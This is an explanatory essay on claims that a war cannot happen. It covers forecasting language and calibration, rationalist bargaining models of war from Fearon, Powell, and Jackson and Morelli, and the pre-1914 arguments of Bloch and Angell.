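# Claims that a war could not happen, and why "no one would choose it" fails as a forecast

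## What it means to say that a war cannot happen

Before many wars, informed people argued that the war could not happen because it would ruin everyone who took part. An impossibility claim is a statement that a particular war could not happen, made either before the event or in retrospect. Its counterpart, the inevitability claim, is that a particular outcome was bound to happen. Historians, political scientists, intelligence analysts and psychologists have studied such claims, which bear on how far anyone can forecast a war or explain one afterwards.

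In 1913, the year before the First World War began, David Starr Jordan made a well-known claim that a great European war was impossible. Jordan was the president of Stanford University and a leader of the American peace movement. "We shall say that it will never come," he said of the war that always threatened and never arrived. "Humanly speaking it is impossible." His reasons were mostly financial. Europe still owed huge sums for old wars, a general war would cost some fifty million dollars a day by an estimate he cited, and the bankers would not lend the money.

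Immediately after this line, as *The American Debate over Modern War, 1871-1914* (1999) points out, Jordan added that the war was not impossible "in the physical sense", since weak and reckless men are capable of any evil. He even allowed that a half-crazed archduke or a harassed minister might set Europe alight. These qualifications change how the line reads, though later writers have often quoted it to show how naive the peace advocates were.

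### The argument in four steps

Written out, the reasoning is short:

1. The war would cost every party more than that party could gain.
2. Governments compare costs with gains, and avoid what costs them more than it brings.
3. A war happens only if some government chooses it.
4. So the war will not happen.

When a forecaster says that a war would cost more than it gains, "cost" means the forecaster's estimate of the damage to a whole country, but a government acts on the costs that its own leaders expect and care about. A utility-based forecast predicts what a government will do from the forecaster's estimate of its costs and benefits, so it is only as good as the match between that estimate and the leaders' own. The match has to hold for every government able to start the war, since any one of them could start it alone.

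Wars are costly, but they still recur. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon sorted explanations for this into three types, each of which gives a way that the argument "no one would choose it" can fail.

Leaders may neglect the costs of war or misunderstand how their own actions will lead to it. A government that mistakenly expects to win in six weeks can reason correctly from that expectation and still choose a disastrous war. A forecaster can also err by overlooking something the government values, such as its standing as a great power, or by comparing war with peace as it is today. A government that expects to be much weaker in ten years compares war with that future instead.

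The people who order a war may benefit from it while soldiers and citizens bear the losses, so a war can ruin a country and still suit its cabinet. Jordan knew this, and complained that those who make wars never go to the front. He got around the problem by arguing that the real decision lay with the great lenders, who had far more to lose than to gain. His forecast therefore depended on a theory of who decides, and even an accurate estimate of the cost of war could not support that theory.

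Even leaders who correctly judge the harm a war would do may end up fighting. Fearon notes that most scholars of war dismiss as naive the view that all wars must be unwanted because they are destructive; many leaders have seen war as "a costly but worthwhile gamble". Leaders may also choose something smaller than war, such as an ultimatum, that carries a risk of war. Suppose a government values a successful ultimatum at 10, a war at −30 and leaving things as they are at 0, and thinks the ultimatum has a one in five chance of leading to war. The ultimatum's expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, which is better than 0, so the government sends it even though it regards war as a calamity. Over five separate crises with the same odds, the chance of at least one war is about two in three.

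More generally, if $G$ is the gain from a successful threat and $C$ the cost of war, the threat is worth making whenever the chance of war is below $G/(G+C)$. In the example the limit is 25 percent. If the war were thirty-three times as costly, the limit would fall to 1 percent. It never reaches zero while there is anything to gain. The ruinousness of a war is therefore a good reason to expect governments to run smaller risks of it, and a poor reason to expect them to run none. (Two governments could both save the cost of fighting by settling, and why they sometimes fail to do so is the question from which bargaining theory starts.)

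### Four claims that sound alike

Someone who says that a war cannot happen may mean any of four things, and different evidence counts against each.

| Claim | What it is about | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The war would not pay | Costs and gains | A party that came out better off |
| The war is improbable | Odds | Frequent wars in comparable cases |
| The war is impossible | Odds of exactly zero | A single war |
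| The war would be wrong | What people ought to do | A moral argument, but no event |

The outbreak of war in 1914 refuted only the claim that war was impossible. Norman Angell and Ivan Bloch, the best-known writers on the subject, had argued at length that a war would not pay, and that claim could still be true, because a war can begin and ruin everyone in it.

Forecasters move easily from "improbable" to "impossible" because ordinary words for odds are imprecise. *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent's essay on the language of American intelligence estimates, set out a scale with certainty at 100 percent, impossibility at 0, and everything possible in between. "Almost certainly not" stood at about 7 percent, give or take 5. Kent's example of an impossibility was that Yugoslavia might break off along its borders and vanish from the face of the earth.

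In March 1951 the board on which Kent sat called an invasion of Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but learned that State Department planners had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. He then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. On Kent's scale, no war between armed neighbours is close to impossible, and a commentator who calls one impossible usually means a low probability that they have not stated.

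Words like "unthinkable" mix moral judgement into a forecast. *The American Debate over Modern War* reads Jordan as really implying that war among the great powers might become impossible if elites and the public recognised what a catastrophe it would be. A campaigner has good reason to talk this way, since people who believe the claim may help to make it true, but it is a bad way to forecast. In March 1914, months before war broke out, The Spectator's review *A Peace Boanerges* called Jordan's desire for peace "very laudable" but judged his book "a good cause damaged by exaggeration".

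### "Bound to happen"

The word "inevitable" is ambiguous in a similar way. A historian who calls a war inevitable may mean that it had deep causes, that it was likely, that nothing could have stopped it, or that nobody in particular deserves the blame. A war with deep causes may still have had a good chance of being avoided, and particular people may still be to blame for a war that was likely.

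Whether an outcome was inevitable also depends on how broadly it is described. *What If Counterfactuals Never Existed?*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, reviews a book by Richard Evans, a historian of Germany. Evans distinguishes strong determinism, in which social and economic forces dictate the direction of events, from a much weaker kind, in which they limit the available options. He holds that German democracy was essentially doomed by the early 1930s, but accepts that this cannot explain why the Nazis came to power in 1933 when a military dictatorship might have done so instead. Similarly, "some war between great powers was bound to come within a generation" is a much weaker claim than "this war was bound to come in this month between these countries", and people often use evidence for the weaker claim to support the stronger one.

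Historians sometimes call an event overdetermined, meaning that it had so many causes that it would still have happened even if one had been absent. This is a respectable argument for inevitability, but it requires showing that the remaining causes would have been enough. A long list of causes does not show this, because every cause on it may have been necessary.

Taken literally, "impossible" puts the chance of a war at 0 and "inevitable" puts it at 1. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999) gives a theoretical reason to distrust both. It builds on Fearon's account and argues that the conditions Fearon identified are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that any sufficient account has to leave the onset of war partly to chance. Explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is then like explaining why a coin came up heads. This conclusion depends on the model, and a historian who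 has read the cabinet minutes may know much more about one crisis than the model allows for. Still, anyone who claims certainty about a single case needs to explain why chance has no part in it.

### The same words before and after

Someone who says in advance that a war cannot happen is making a forecast, which will be proved wrong if the war starts. Someone who says in retrospect that a war could never have happened is explaining why it did not, and no later event can contradict that explanation. Later events cannot contradict retrospective claims of inevitability either, since people make them only about things that did happen. A retrospective claim can use the same words as a forecast, but it needs some other kind of test.

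People's view of a war can change abruptly once it starts. The philosopher Henri Bergson recalled that until August 1914 the war had seemed to him "at one and the same time as probable and as impossible", and that when it came he was struck by how little fuss there was. Jean-Pierre Dupuy, in *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, generalizes from this that a catastrophe soon seems normal once it has happened, whereas one that people prevent still seems impossible, so their efforts look wasted. Bergson was recalling this later, so his account is not the best evidence of what he felt in July. But it is consistent with a speaker's observation in the Carnegie Council's *Was World War I Inevitable?* that not many people in 1914 expected a major war, though some feared one.

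People also tend to see an outcome as more predictable once they know it, which is called hindsight bias. Someone who put the chance of war at 30 percent in June may sincerely remember in September, after war has broken out, having thought it more likely than not. Psychologists have studied this effect in experiments.

One way to test a claim about the past is with a counterfactual, a statement about what would have followed if something had been different, such as "If the archduke's driver had taken another road, there would have been no war that summer." Sunstein's main objection to Evans, who thinks counterfactuals are of little use to serious history, is that nobody can name a cause without one. The claim that President Kennedy's assassination caused the Vietnam War is also a claim about what would have happened if he had lived. Likewise, the claim that fear of ruin kept the peace in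 some crisis implies that less frightened governments would have fought.

### Judging forecasts by the many

The other way to test a claim about one war is to find the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a defined class of comparable cases. In *Beginning the Great War* (Cambridge University Press, 2014), the political scientist Jack Levy counts four wars between great powers from 1815 to 1914, all between 1853 and 1871. That is about one every twenty-five years over the whole century. A forecaster in 1913 who counted only the years since 1871 would have found none, and neither period contained a general war involving every great power. The base rate depends on the class one chooses, and a count of zero over forty years is weak evidence that the true chance is zero.

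Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. The simplest version, which the statistician Philip Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, calls overall calibration, compares two averages over a long run of $N$ forecasts:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} e_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability the forecaster gave to event $k$, and $e_k$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Dawid treats this as a minimal "sanity check". A forecaster who fails it is doing something wrong, but one who passes may still know very little. If one crisis in ten leads to war, a forecaster can pass by saying "10 percent" every time. A stricter check is to take each level of confidence separately. For example, about nine in ten of the events a forecaster calls 90 percent likely should happen.

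Experts often fail the stricter check. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. Statements the officials gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true only about 60 percent of the time, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025). An older study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock bears more closely on words like "impossible" and "inevitable". Tetlock collected 82,361 predictions from 284 experts. According to a review of his later book *Superforecasting*, about 15 percent of the events to which the experts gave little or no chance happened anyway, and about 27 percent of the events they considered sure things did not. "Little or no chance" includes small odds as well as none, so some of those events should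 have happened, but not as many as 15 percent. Tetlock and colleagues later complained, in *Long range subjective probability*, that reviewers often exaggerated how poorly the experts did. Neither study was confined to wars, so neither gives an error rate for predictions of war, but both give reason to discount anyone's certainty.

Such counts can be distorted by a selection effect, which arises when the cases we see are not a fair sample of all cases. Imagine a forecaster who gives a 10 percent chance of war in each of twenty crises, two of which end in war. The forecasts match the outcomes exactly, but critics who look them up only after a war will see two forecasts of 10 percent and conclude that the forecaster was badly wrong twice. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes this bias for extreme events in general, along with the bad incentive it creates. Forecasters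 who expect a review only after a disaster benefit from exaggerating the danger, because nobody checks the false alarms. Jordan's fame is partly due to the same selection effect. People quote his remark because the war broke out so soon after it, and they have had much less reason to quote the many Americans who disagreed with him at the time.

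## Why governments fight wars that leave every side worse off

When two countries fight over a province, one of them usually ends up with it, and both lose lives and money. They could have agreed on the same outcome beforehand and avoided those losses. Fearon considers this the central puzzle about war.

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, A has a 60 percent chance of winning all of it, and each side loses 15 by fighting. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 15 = 45 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25 to B. Those values add up to 70 because the war destroys 30. A prefers any deal that gives it more than 45 to war, and B prefers any deal that leaves it more than 25, which means A gets less than 75. So both sides prefer any division that gives A between 45 and 75 to war.

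These divisions make up the bargaining range, the set of settlements that both sides would prefer to fighting. If the prize counts as 1, $p$ is A's chance of winning, and $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the two costs of war, then A's share $x$ has to satisfy

$$p - c_A < x < p + c_B$$

The width of the range is $c_A + c_B$, the total cost of the war. If each side's cost doubled from 15 to 30, the range would widen from 45–75 to 30–90. A more destructive war therefore leaves more room for a deal. But showing that a war would be too costly shows only that a deal exists, not that the governments will find it and keep to it.

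A war can also leave both sides worse off than some deal would, yet leave one of them better off than it is now. Suppose A now holds 30 of the 100. War is worth 45 to A, so A would rather fight than carry on, even though the fighting would destroy 30. B could prevent this by handing over a little more than 15. A forecaster who sees only that the war would destroy more than A could gain will miss the danger if B does not make the offer.

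The costs of war in the model are relative to the stakes. As Fearon points out, two states with little to win from each other have high costs in this sense even if neither expects much damage. But a devastating war can have a modest cost for a government that puts an enormous value on winning. Calculating these costs therefore requires estimating how much each government values winning, as well as the likely deaths and debt.

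The result assumes only that there is some true probability that A would win, that the prize is divisible, and that the leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake. (Fearon names Hitler as a possible exception to the last.) Given these assumptions, several familiar explanations of war are incomplete. No world government stops states from using force, but that does not explain why they would choose a destructive method when a less destructive one is available. It is also not enough that each side expected to gain from fighting, because each could have gained more from a deal, so a full explanation must include what prevented the deal.

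### What each side hides

One obstacle to a deal is private information, which is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve but the other doesn't. Suppose the prize is still 100 and A still has a 60 percent chance of winning, but only B knows what a war would cost B. A thinks there is a 30 percent chance that B's cost is 5 and a 70 percent chance that it is 25. A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or fights.

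If B's cost is 5, war is worth 35 to B, so B will accept a demand of up to 65. If B's cost is 25, war is worth only 15, and B will accept a demand of up to 85. A can demand 65 and be sure of getting it. Or it can demand 85, which has an expected value of

$$0.7 \times 85 + 0.3 \times 45 = 73$$

This is better than the 65 A would get from the safe deal, so A demands 85 and accepts a 30 percent risk of war. If war comes, it is worth 45 to A, 20 less than the safe deal. A knew this when it made the demand, and by its own valuation it was still right to make it.

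A would switch to the safe demand only if its cost of war rose above about 42, nearly three times the original 15. At a cost of 30, the bold demand is still worth 68.5, more than the safe demand. A high enough cost does deter A in this example, but a forecaster would need to know the threshold, which depends on what A believes about B.

B cannot solve this problem just by telling A what its costs are. If B's costs were high, it would gain 20 by claiming they were low, because A would then demand 65 instead of 85. A knows this, so it ignores the claim. Fearon proves a general version for cases in which A does not choose its demand at random: if B loses nothing by making an announcement, A will make the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war does not change. This is why governments often discount each other's warnings, as Berlin did with Russia's in July 1914.

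To be believed, B has to do something that a less determined government would be unwilling to do, such as mobilising troops, signing an alliance, or making a public promise that its own citizens would punish it for breaking. Many such steps are convincing because they are dangerous. A government that is ready to fight has less to fear from them, so taking them is evidence that it is ready. A government may therefore rationally run a real risk of war to show that it is not bluffing, and this can leave the total risk higher than before.

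The same problem affects estimates of who would win. If A puts its own chance at 60 percent and B puts its own at 75 percent, then war looks worth 45 to A and 60 to B. These add up to 105, so no division of 100 can satisfy both. With total costs of 30, this happens whenever the two estimates add up to more than 130 percent.

Fearon's example is the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders and most European observers thought Russia would almost certainly win. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region than Russia had about Japan's, and it knew how much its own army had improved over the previous decade. Most historians who have studied the case think the Japanese government would have compromised if Russia had. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and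 if Japan had backed them up by explaining how it planned to win, the plan might no longer have worked.

This account fits some wars badly. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), notes that 70 of the 123 civil wars begun between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, and 39 lasted at least ten. After a few years of fighting, both sides usually have a fair idea of what the other can do, so ignorance is a poor explanation for the later years. The account also fits the approach of war in 1939 badly. In the standard models, a state that knows exactly what its rival wants will always concede enough to avoid a war, because it loses less by conceding than by fighting. But Britain became less willing to concede as it learned more about Hitler. A few days before the war, Lord Halifax, the Foreign Secretary, wrote of Hitler's demand for territory to the east, "I don't see any way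 of accommodating him."

Powell accepts that uncertainty mattered in the 1930s. Hitler kept hoping that Britain would give way, and might have delayed the attack on Poland if he had been certain that it would not. But Germany attacked Britain in the summer of 1940 even though Britain had by then made its position very clear. Powell concludes that the two governments would probably have fought at some point even with full knowledge of each other. If so, the war must have had a cause other than private information.

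### Promises that will not last

Suppose now that neither side hides anything from the other. A and B divide a prize of 100 this year and another prize of 100 next year. A has an 80 percent chance of winning a war this year, but only a 20 percent chance next year. If they fight, each side loses 15, and the winner takes everything from then on.

If A fights now, it can expect 0.8 × 200 − 15 = 145. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most 100 this year. Next year B could expect 0.8 × 100 − 15 = 65 from starting a war, so B will leave A at most 35. Peace is therefore worth at most 135 to A, so A attacks.

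War is worth 145 to A and 25 to B, a total of 170 out of a possible 200. If A got 80 and B got 20 in each of the two years, A would end up with 160 and B with 40, so both would be better off than if they fought. B would gladly promise this, but next year it will be able to expect 65 from fighting, so it will have no reason to accept 20. Peace is worthwhile for A only if B leaves it at least 45 in the second year, and B will have reason to leave it at most 35. A treaty doesn't help unless somebody can enforce it. The gap of 10 would remain even if A knew B's intentions perfectly and B were sincere today.

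This is a commitment problem: a deal fails because one side would later have reason to break it. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger, and need not fear an attack. The war also happens because the two sides agree on how strong each is now and will be next year. If A had not noticed its decline, it would have stayed at peace.

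Powell's contribution was to find the general condition behind many different models of this kind. Let $T$ be everything there is to divide, let $M_A$ and $M_B$ be what each side could secure by fighting now, and let $M_B'$ be what the rising side could secure by fighting later. In peace, A can never get more than $T - M_B'$, because B will always hold out for $M_B'$. So A fights if $M_A > T - M_B'$. Subtracting $M_B$ from both sides and rearranging gives

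$$M_B' - M_B > T - (M_A + M_B)$$

The left side is the growth in B's power, and the right side is what the two governments save by not fighting. War follows whenever the left side is larger. In the example, B's figure rises by 40, from 25 to 65, while they save only 30 by not fighting.

The condition also shows when cost does prevent war. In the example, the shift is 40 whatever the war costs, and the saving from avoiding war is the two sides' costs added together. If a war cost each side more than 20, A would not attack. In Powell's longer-running model, where a war permanently destroys some fraction $d$ of what is in dispute and the states care a great deal about the future, the declining side attacks if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than $d/(1-d)$. If war destroys a fifth of the value, that means a fall of more than 25 percentage points. If it destroys half, the fall would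 have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible. So, at least for this one mechanism, a war can be too ruinous to start, but the argument requires that both governments expect the same level of ruin and measure it against everything in dispute.

Powell shows that the same condition covers two other kinds of commitment problem that Fearon had described separately. One arises when striking first gives an advantage. In the earlier example, the two sides dispute a single prize of 100 and each faces war costs of 15. If A has an 80 percent chance of winning when it attacks first but only 40 percent when B does, A will accept peace only if it gets at least 65. B has a 60 percent chance if it attacks first, so it needs at least 45. Those shares add up to 110, so no division of the prize satisfies both sides. A side that keeps negotiating gives the other the chance to strike first, which is itself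 a shift in power. Fearon doubts that this has often caused a war by itself, since the states had usually lived in peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks it more likely that the first-strike advantage narrows the bargaining range and makes other problems worse.

The remaining kind involves territory that makes its owner stronger. In 1939 Stalin demanded small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a damaging war that both had wished to avoid. Fearon later showed that a series of small concessions need not lead to war as long as each changes the balance of power only slightly. Powell adds that a concession that shifts the balance sharply can lead to war, for example when the land contains the only mountain pass.

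Peace can also be expensive, because states have to pay every year for the forces that deter an attack. The models so far leave out this expense. In a 1953 letter that Powell quotes, President Eisenhower worried about having to match the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons indefinitely. "The cost would either drive us to war", he wrote, or into some form of dictatorship. Eisenhower seems to have believed that deterrence would work, but he feared it might cost more in the long run than a war fought at a good moment. The United States did not start that war, so the letter shows only that a head of government made the comparison.

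*War Is in the Error Term* objects that commitment problems explain why wars start but make it hard to see why they stop. If A fights because it cannot trust a stronger B, the war can end only once the fighting has removed the reason for distrust. And if both sides can foresee the eventual settlement, they should be able to adopt it at the start. The models get around this by assuming that a war settles matters for good, with the winner taking everything. That assumption is reasonable for a war that destroys a rival's capacity to recover, but not for a short war over a border district. The article infers that wars caused by commitment problems should be rare, long and very costly, and that this prospect should deter many governments from starting one.

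Laboratory experiments can test whether people respond to the problem as the theory predicts, by varying the chance that there will be a future. If next year's prize exists only with probability $q$, then war now is worth 65 + 80$q$ to A, and peace is worth at most 100 + 35$q$. A attacks only if $q$ is above about 78 percent. A more likely future therefore makes war more attractive, whereas the usual lesson of repeated games is that a longer future makes people cooperate more. Dustin Tingley, a political scientist, tested this prediction in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011). Paid subjects divided a resource over repeated rounds while their bargaining strength changed, and Tingley varied how likely play was to continue. When another round was more likely, the subjects reached more wasteful outcomes, as the model predicts. The experiment supports the reasoning about incentives, but it does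 not show how often real governments face such sharp shifts in power, or how well they foresee them.

### Stakes that nobody can divide

Some prizes seem impossible to share, such as a throne or a holy place that both sides may regard as theirs alone. Fearon accepted that this could explain a war, since there might be no division inside the bargaining range, but he doubted that it explained many. States can add money or other issues to a deal, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana and Alaska. They could also take turns, though Fearon remarks that doubtless nobody thought to suggest this for the two candidates in the dispute over the Spanish throne that led to the Franco-Prussian War. Or they could draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done to share out construction contracts without a war.

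Powell argues that indivisible stakes are not a separate explanation for war. If the prize of 100 in the earlier example could not be split, a war would give A a 60 percent chance of winning it, and each side would lose 15 by fighting. Fighting would therefore be worth 45 to A and 25 to B. A lottery with the same odds would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B, so even with an indivisible prize, there is an agreement that both sides prefer to war.

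The draw fails because the loser would still gain by fighting. If B loses, it has nothing, and a war would be worth 25 to it. If A loses, a war would be worth 45 to it. Both sides know this beforehand. Powell compares the situation to a contract dispute between two firms, which will go to arbitration to save legal fees provided that the loser cannot then go to court. The problem is again one of commitment. This correction reduces Fearon's list to two mechanisms, and it means that a historian can't explain a war over a city just by showing that both sides thought it indivisible. The historian also has to show why neither could trust the other to honour some way of settling who got it.

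### Leaders who take the gains and escape the costs

So far this section has treated each country as a single decision-maker. Fearon set aside the possibility that leaders gain from a war while others bear the losses, though he thought it very important in practice. Jackson and Morelli included this possibility in a bargaining model in *Political Bias and War* (2007). They define a leader's political bias as the leader's share of the gains from war divided by the leader's share of what the country has at risk. A leader with a bias of 1 faces the same balance of gains and losses as the country. The gains can include prestige, a stronger army or a better chance of re-election, as well as money. Bias can fall below 1, for instance if the leader would be removed from office after losing a war.

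In one of their examples, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning. A war costs each country 10, and the loser also hands 40 to the winner. The attacking country's expected gain is 0.5 × 40 = 20 and its expected loss is 10 + 0.5 × 40 = 30, so it expects to end up 10 worse off. If its leader holds a tenth of the national wealth but would take a fifth of the spoils, the leader's bias is 2. That leader expects to gain a fifth of 20, which is 4, and to lose a tenth of 30, which is 3, and so would profit from a war that makes the country poorer on average. Any leader with a bias above 1.5 would want to attack here.

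The other country can still try to buy the leader off. If its own leader is unbiased, it will pay up to 10, which is what it expects to lose from a war. The outcome depends on how biased the would-be attacker is:

| Attacker's bias | Expected gain, weighted by bias | Expected loss | Payment needed to prevent war | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 | None | Peace |
| 2 | 40 | 30 | 5 | Peace after a payment |
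| 3 | 60 | 30 | 10 | Peace after the largest payment the victim will make |
| 4 | 80 | 30 | 12.5 | War |

Jackson and Morelli prove that two unbiased leaders will never fight if they can make payments and rely on each other to keep the peace afterwards. They suggest this may be why democracies rarely fight one another, assuming that democratic leaders are usually less biased. If nobody can enforce the peace, payments become riskier because they strengthen the recipient. In another of their examples, a payment of 8 prevents a war but a payment of 10 does not, because the extra money raises the attacker's chance of victory too much.

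In Jackson and Morelli's model, citizens who bear the costs of war may still want a hawkish leader. A country whose leader has a bias of 3 collects 10 from its neighbour without fighting, so even an unbiased citizen is better off with such a leader, as long as the neighbour can be relied on to pay. Jackson and Morelli then have the country choose its leader before it knows how large the spoils of war would be. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the winner will take 40 and a 10 percent chance that it will take 60. If the spoils are 60, a leader with a bias of 3 will want more than the neighbour will pay, and there will be a war. Citizens who choose this leader knowingly accept a 10 percent chance of a war that they expect to leave them worse off. They still do better on average, with an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, against 5.5 for a more moderate leader with a bias of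 2.

Forecasting peace on the ground that the people will not stand for war has a serious flaw, because the people who will suffer may hold the decision themselves and use it to choose a leader who drives a hard bargain. The model's weakness is that a leader's bias is hard to measure. Inferring bias from the leader's decision to go to war makes the explanation circular, so independent evidence has to come from what the leader stood to gain or lose.

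### Choosing a risk and choosing a war

A government's threat to start a war that would destroy both sides is hard to believe. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, described an alternative that he called the threat that leaves something to chance. The government takes a step that makes war somewhat more likely through events that neither side fully controls, such as a clash between patrols or a false alarm. It can credibly threaten to create that risk even if no one believes it would start the war on purpose.

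A government that would never start a war outright may still accept a small chance of one, as when it issues an ultimatum. In a single crisis, both sides can take such risks in turn, each expecting the other to back down at the next step. If each step carries a 10 percent chance of war, the chance that war has broken out after five steps is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent, even though neither government expected any of its own steps to lead to war.

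In *The Causes of War* (1973), the Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey rejected the idea that wars begin by accident. He argued that governments often do not intend a war to be as long or bloody as it becomes, and never intend to lose it, but they do intend to fight. It is very hard to find a major war that began without a deliberate decision by at least one government.

In this section's models, as in Blainey's account, war starts because a government chooses it. When A demands 85 and B turns out to have a low cost of war, B fights on purpose, because war is worth 35 to it and the deal is worth 15. A chose only a demand that carried a 30 percent chance of war, much as a speeding driver chooses a higher chance of a crash without choosing to crash. The same war can therefore be "deliberate" for the government that gave the order and "unwanted" for the one whose demand provoked it. Blainey's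 point also gives limited support to the claim that a war could not happen. Even if every war needs a government that chooses it, that government chooses among the options it has left, and its rival's earlier gambles may have removed the good ones.

Blainey's own theory was that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". Fearon shows that wars can begin without such a disagreement. A and B agreed throughout that A had a 60 percent chance of winning, but A did not know how much B minded fighting. In the two-year example, they agreed about everything.

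Schelling's version needs more than this, since it depends on events that really are outside both governments' control. Blainey's challenge still has some force here, because a patrol that opens fire leads to war only if a government decides to go to war over it. But the clash changes the choice the governments face. Backing down may now look like weakness, or waiting may mean being attacked first, so a government that would not have fought the day before may now prefer to.

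### Why the theory cannot pick out the next war

The theory identifies what must be true for a war to occur between well-informed, calculating governments, but not which crisis will end in one. *War Is in the Error Term* explains why this is so when the cause is private information. When country A makes a demand of country B, it uses everything it knows about B's willingness to fight, and it would have asked for less if B had looked tougher. Whether war follows then depends on what A did not know, which can't have influenced its demand. The article compares A to an archer who has allowed for the wind and the distance, and whose remaining misses are in no particular direction. An outside forecaster can do better only by knowing something about B that A's own government has failed to find out.

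The article went on to claim that when its conditions for war are met, war should follow about half the time. This was a mistake. Coletta and Gartzke (2003), in *Testing War in the Error Term*, corrected it. The original calculation had A aim its demand at the average opponent, and so ignored the fact that A also suffers if the demand leads to war. The corrected version uses a prize of 100 and even odds. A's cost is $c_A$, and B's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to some maximum $C$. The chance of war is then

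$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{c_A}{2C}$$

as long as this is not negative. With a maximum of 50 for B and a cost of 20 for A, the chance is 30 percent. If A's cost rises to 40, the chance falls to 10 percent, and at 50 it reaches zero, because no demand beyond an even split is worth the risk it brings.

The correction partly supports the claim that a war can be too costly to happen, because in this model war becomes less likely as its cost rises, and a high enough cost to the side making the demand can rule it out. But the result depends on $C$, the highest cost A thinks a war could impose on B, and on the assumption that every cost up to $C$ is equally likely. Coletta and Gartzke point out that researchers have little hope of measuring these quantities well enough to test the formula. Measuring them would be even harder for a forecaster in the middle of a crisis.

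So the theory is more useful for predicting peace than war. Most pairs of countries have no serious quarrel, or lack the means to reach each other, and a forecaster can safely predict that they will not fight. Among the remaining pairs, the forecaster can use the theory to look for conditions that raise the danger, such as a rapid shift in power or a government with good reasons to bluff. But Fearon conceded that hidden information and the lack of an enforcer are always present in international politics, so neither can explain by itself why one dispute ends in war and another does not.

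Once a war has begun, it is also easy to say that one side must have been more resolved than the other thought, but the only evidence for this may be the war itself. Powell warns of a related mathematical problem, which is that when the players in a bargaining game have private information, almost any behaviour can be consistent with some solution of the game. This makes it hard to rule out an explanation based on private information by logic alone. Applying one to a particular war requires documents that show what each government believed at the time.

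The documents do not support one prediction of the theory. If leaders were as rational as the models assume, a rival's refusal to back down should sometimes lead them to think that the rival is stronger than they had supposed and that their own chances in a war are worse. Fearon knew of no clear case of a leader reasoning this way in a crisis, although leaders very often revise their opinion of how *willing* a rival is to fight. He took this as a sign that when governments disagree about who would win, the cause may more often be the limits of their own judgement than information the other side has kept secret.

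## What Europeans expected before 1914 and what their governments chose

Books, letters and speeches from the years before 1914 show what people expected, while minutes, telegrams and diaries from the summer of 1914 show what governments decided and what they thought would follow. Both are relevant to the claim that nobody would choose a ruinous war.

### Three writers who thought a great war would be futile or worse

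Ivan Bloch came closest to claiming outright that war was impossible. He was a Warsaw banker who left finance and spent eight years on a six-volume study of future war. The journalist W. T. Stead brought out the last volume in English as *Is War Now Impossible?* (1899), a title he chose himself, and added a record of his conversations with Bloch. In them, Bloch said that a war between the great alliances had become "absolutely impossible". He meant that no government could fight such a war through to a victory worth having. He left open that a government might start one, since he said that any attempt "would result in suicide". His claim did not cover colonial campaigns or wars like the recent one between Spain and the United States.

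Bloch's reasoning began with the rifle. A soldier could now fire twelve times as many shots a minute as in 1870. Smokeless powder hid him, and his bullets flew so flat that they could kill anyone in their path for a mile or more. He cited an estimate that 100 men in a trench could hit 336 out of 400 attackers while they crossed 300 yards of open ground. Attackers would need to outnumber defenders by about eight to one, so both sides would dig in. After terrible slaughter, the generals would stop trying to break through. The armies would sit facing each other while the war cut off trade and used up food and money. The war would end in famine, bankruptcy and "the break-up of the whole social organisation".

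Much of what Bloch predicted happened. The armies in the west dug in within months, and four empires had fallen by the end of the war and its aftermath. But Bloch expected commanders to stop ordering frontal attacks after one or two massacres, and they went on ordering them for four years. He also underrated how long a modern state could borrow, ration and conscript. The American peace campaigner Edwin Mead, who introduced a later edition of Bloch's *The Future of War*, credited the work with helping to bring about the Hague peace conference of 1899. Mead also reported, as one of Bloch's lessons from the Boer War, that artillery was fast becoming useless, but artillery caused most of the combat deaths in 1914–1918.

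Stead asked Bloch whether soldiers agreed that war had become impossible. Bloch said that was too much to expect, because it would leave them without an occupation. A council of Russian military experts had examined Bloch's book at the emperor's request and recommended it for all staff officers despite some mistakes. Such readers could accept much of his account of the battlefield and still prepare for war.

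Norman Angell, who helped to run the *Daily Mail*'s continental edition, argued instead on economic grounds. In *The Great Illusion* (Angell, 1910), he held that conquest no longer enriches the conqueror, because modern wealth rests on credit and contracts. Confiscating property makes credit collapse, which destroys the invader's own wealth too, while respecting property leaves the wealth with its existing owners. Angell pointed out that when Germany annexed Alsace, no individual German gained a mark's worth of Alsatian property. Military strength did not seem to make a country creditworthy either, since Belgian three per cent bonds stood at 96 and German ones at 82.

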